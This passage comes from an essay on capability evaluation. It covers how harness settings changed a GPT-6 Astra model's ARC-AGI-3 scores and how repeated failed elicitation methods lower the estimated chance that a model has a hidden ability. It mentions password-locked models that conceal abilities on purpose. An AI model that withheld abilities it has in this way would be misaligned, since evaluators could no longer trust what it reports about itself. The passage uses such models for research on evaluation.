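A more recent example is ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. The score compares the number of actions a model takes with a human baseline. Models are connected to the test by a harness, software that also decides what information carries over between moves. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported, on the same day, best scores for the same model of 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

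| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes down. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. Even the model's lowest score with the Provider Adapter harness was far above its Standard score at maximum effort. The Standard results alone might have suggested that the model was near its limit, because going from extra high to maximum effort added just 3.4 points.

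OpenAI had found a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026), its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the harness kept the model's reasoning and summarized old messages instead of deleting them. OpenAI has an interest in reporting higher scores, but ARC Prize's results for Astra confirm that such settings can greatly affect them.

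This gap comes mostly from a mismatch between a heavily trained system and its software. OpenAI trains its models to think in private messages that remain part of the conversation, but the harness in the GPT-5.6 Sol tests discarded those messages after every action. A base model has no such training, so it would lose nothing comparable. The scores show that test conditions can hide most of what a finished system can do, but they aren't evidence of an ability left unused since pretraining.

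### What evidence of absence would look like

Although no test can prove that an ability is missing, failures can make it much less likely. Suppose a tester initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has an ability, and uses a method that would bring it out 80% of the time if it were there. If the method fails, the chance that the model has the ability falls to

0.5 × 0.2 / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 17%.

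After three failures by independent methods of this quality, the chance that the model has the ability falls to 0.8%. But if the three methods always fail on the same models, the second and third add no information and the chance stays at 17%. The quality of the methods matters just as much. If each would find an existing ability only 30% of the time, three independent failures still leave a 26% chance that the model has it.

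Planted abilities can help estimate these success rates, but the estimates will be too high if real latent abilities are harder to bring out. If the rate measured on password-locked models were 80% but the true rate were 30%, a tester would report a chance of less than 1% when it was really about one in four.

The methods should also fail for different reasons. Prompting and reinforcement learning both depend on the model sometimes producing a good answer, so both can fail if it never does. Supervised fine-tuning can work even then, but it needs good demonstrations. Probes don't depend on the output, but they can miss information that the network computes only in certain contexts. If all these methods improve at first and then level off at about the same point, a real limit is a more plausible explanation than a flaw in each of them. The near-zero gain from a single method on Claude Sonnet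 4 is much weaker evidence of a limit.

The learning curve during fine-tuning is another clue. If the ability was missing, fine-tuning has to teach it, so the curve should show the signs of teaching that Donoway and colleagues describe, including a large excess description length. Slow learning alone doesn't show that the ability was missing, because the locked models needed hundreds of multiple-choice examples to recover an ability they already had.

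A comparison with a second model would strengthen this evidence. Researchers could pretrain two similar models, one on the full data and one on the same data with everything relevant to the ability removed, and then fine-tune both on the same examples. If both learned at the same rate, the relevant text had probably given the full-data model no head start that this kind of training could use. If the full-data model learned much faster, it probably already had part of the ability, even if every earlier attempt to bring it out had failed.
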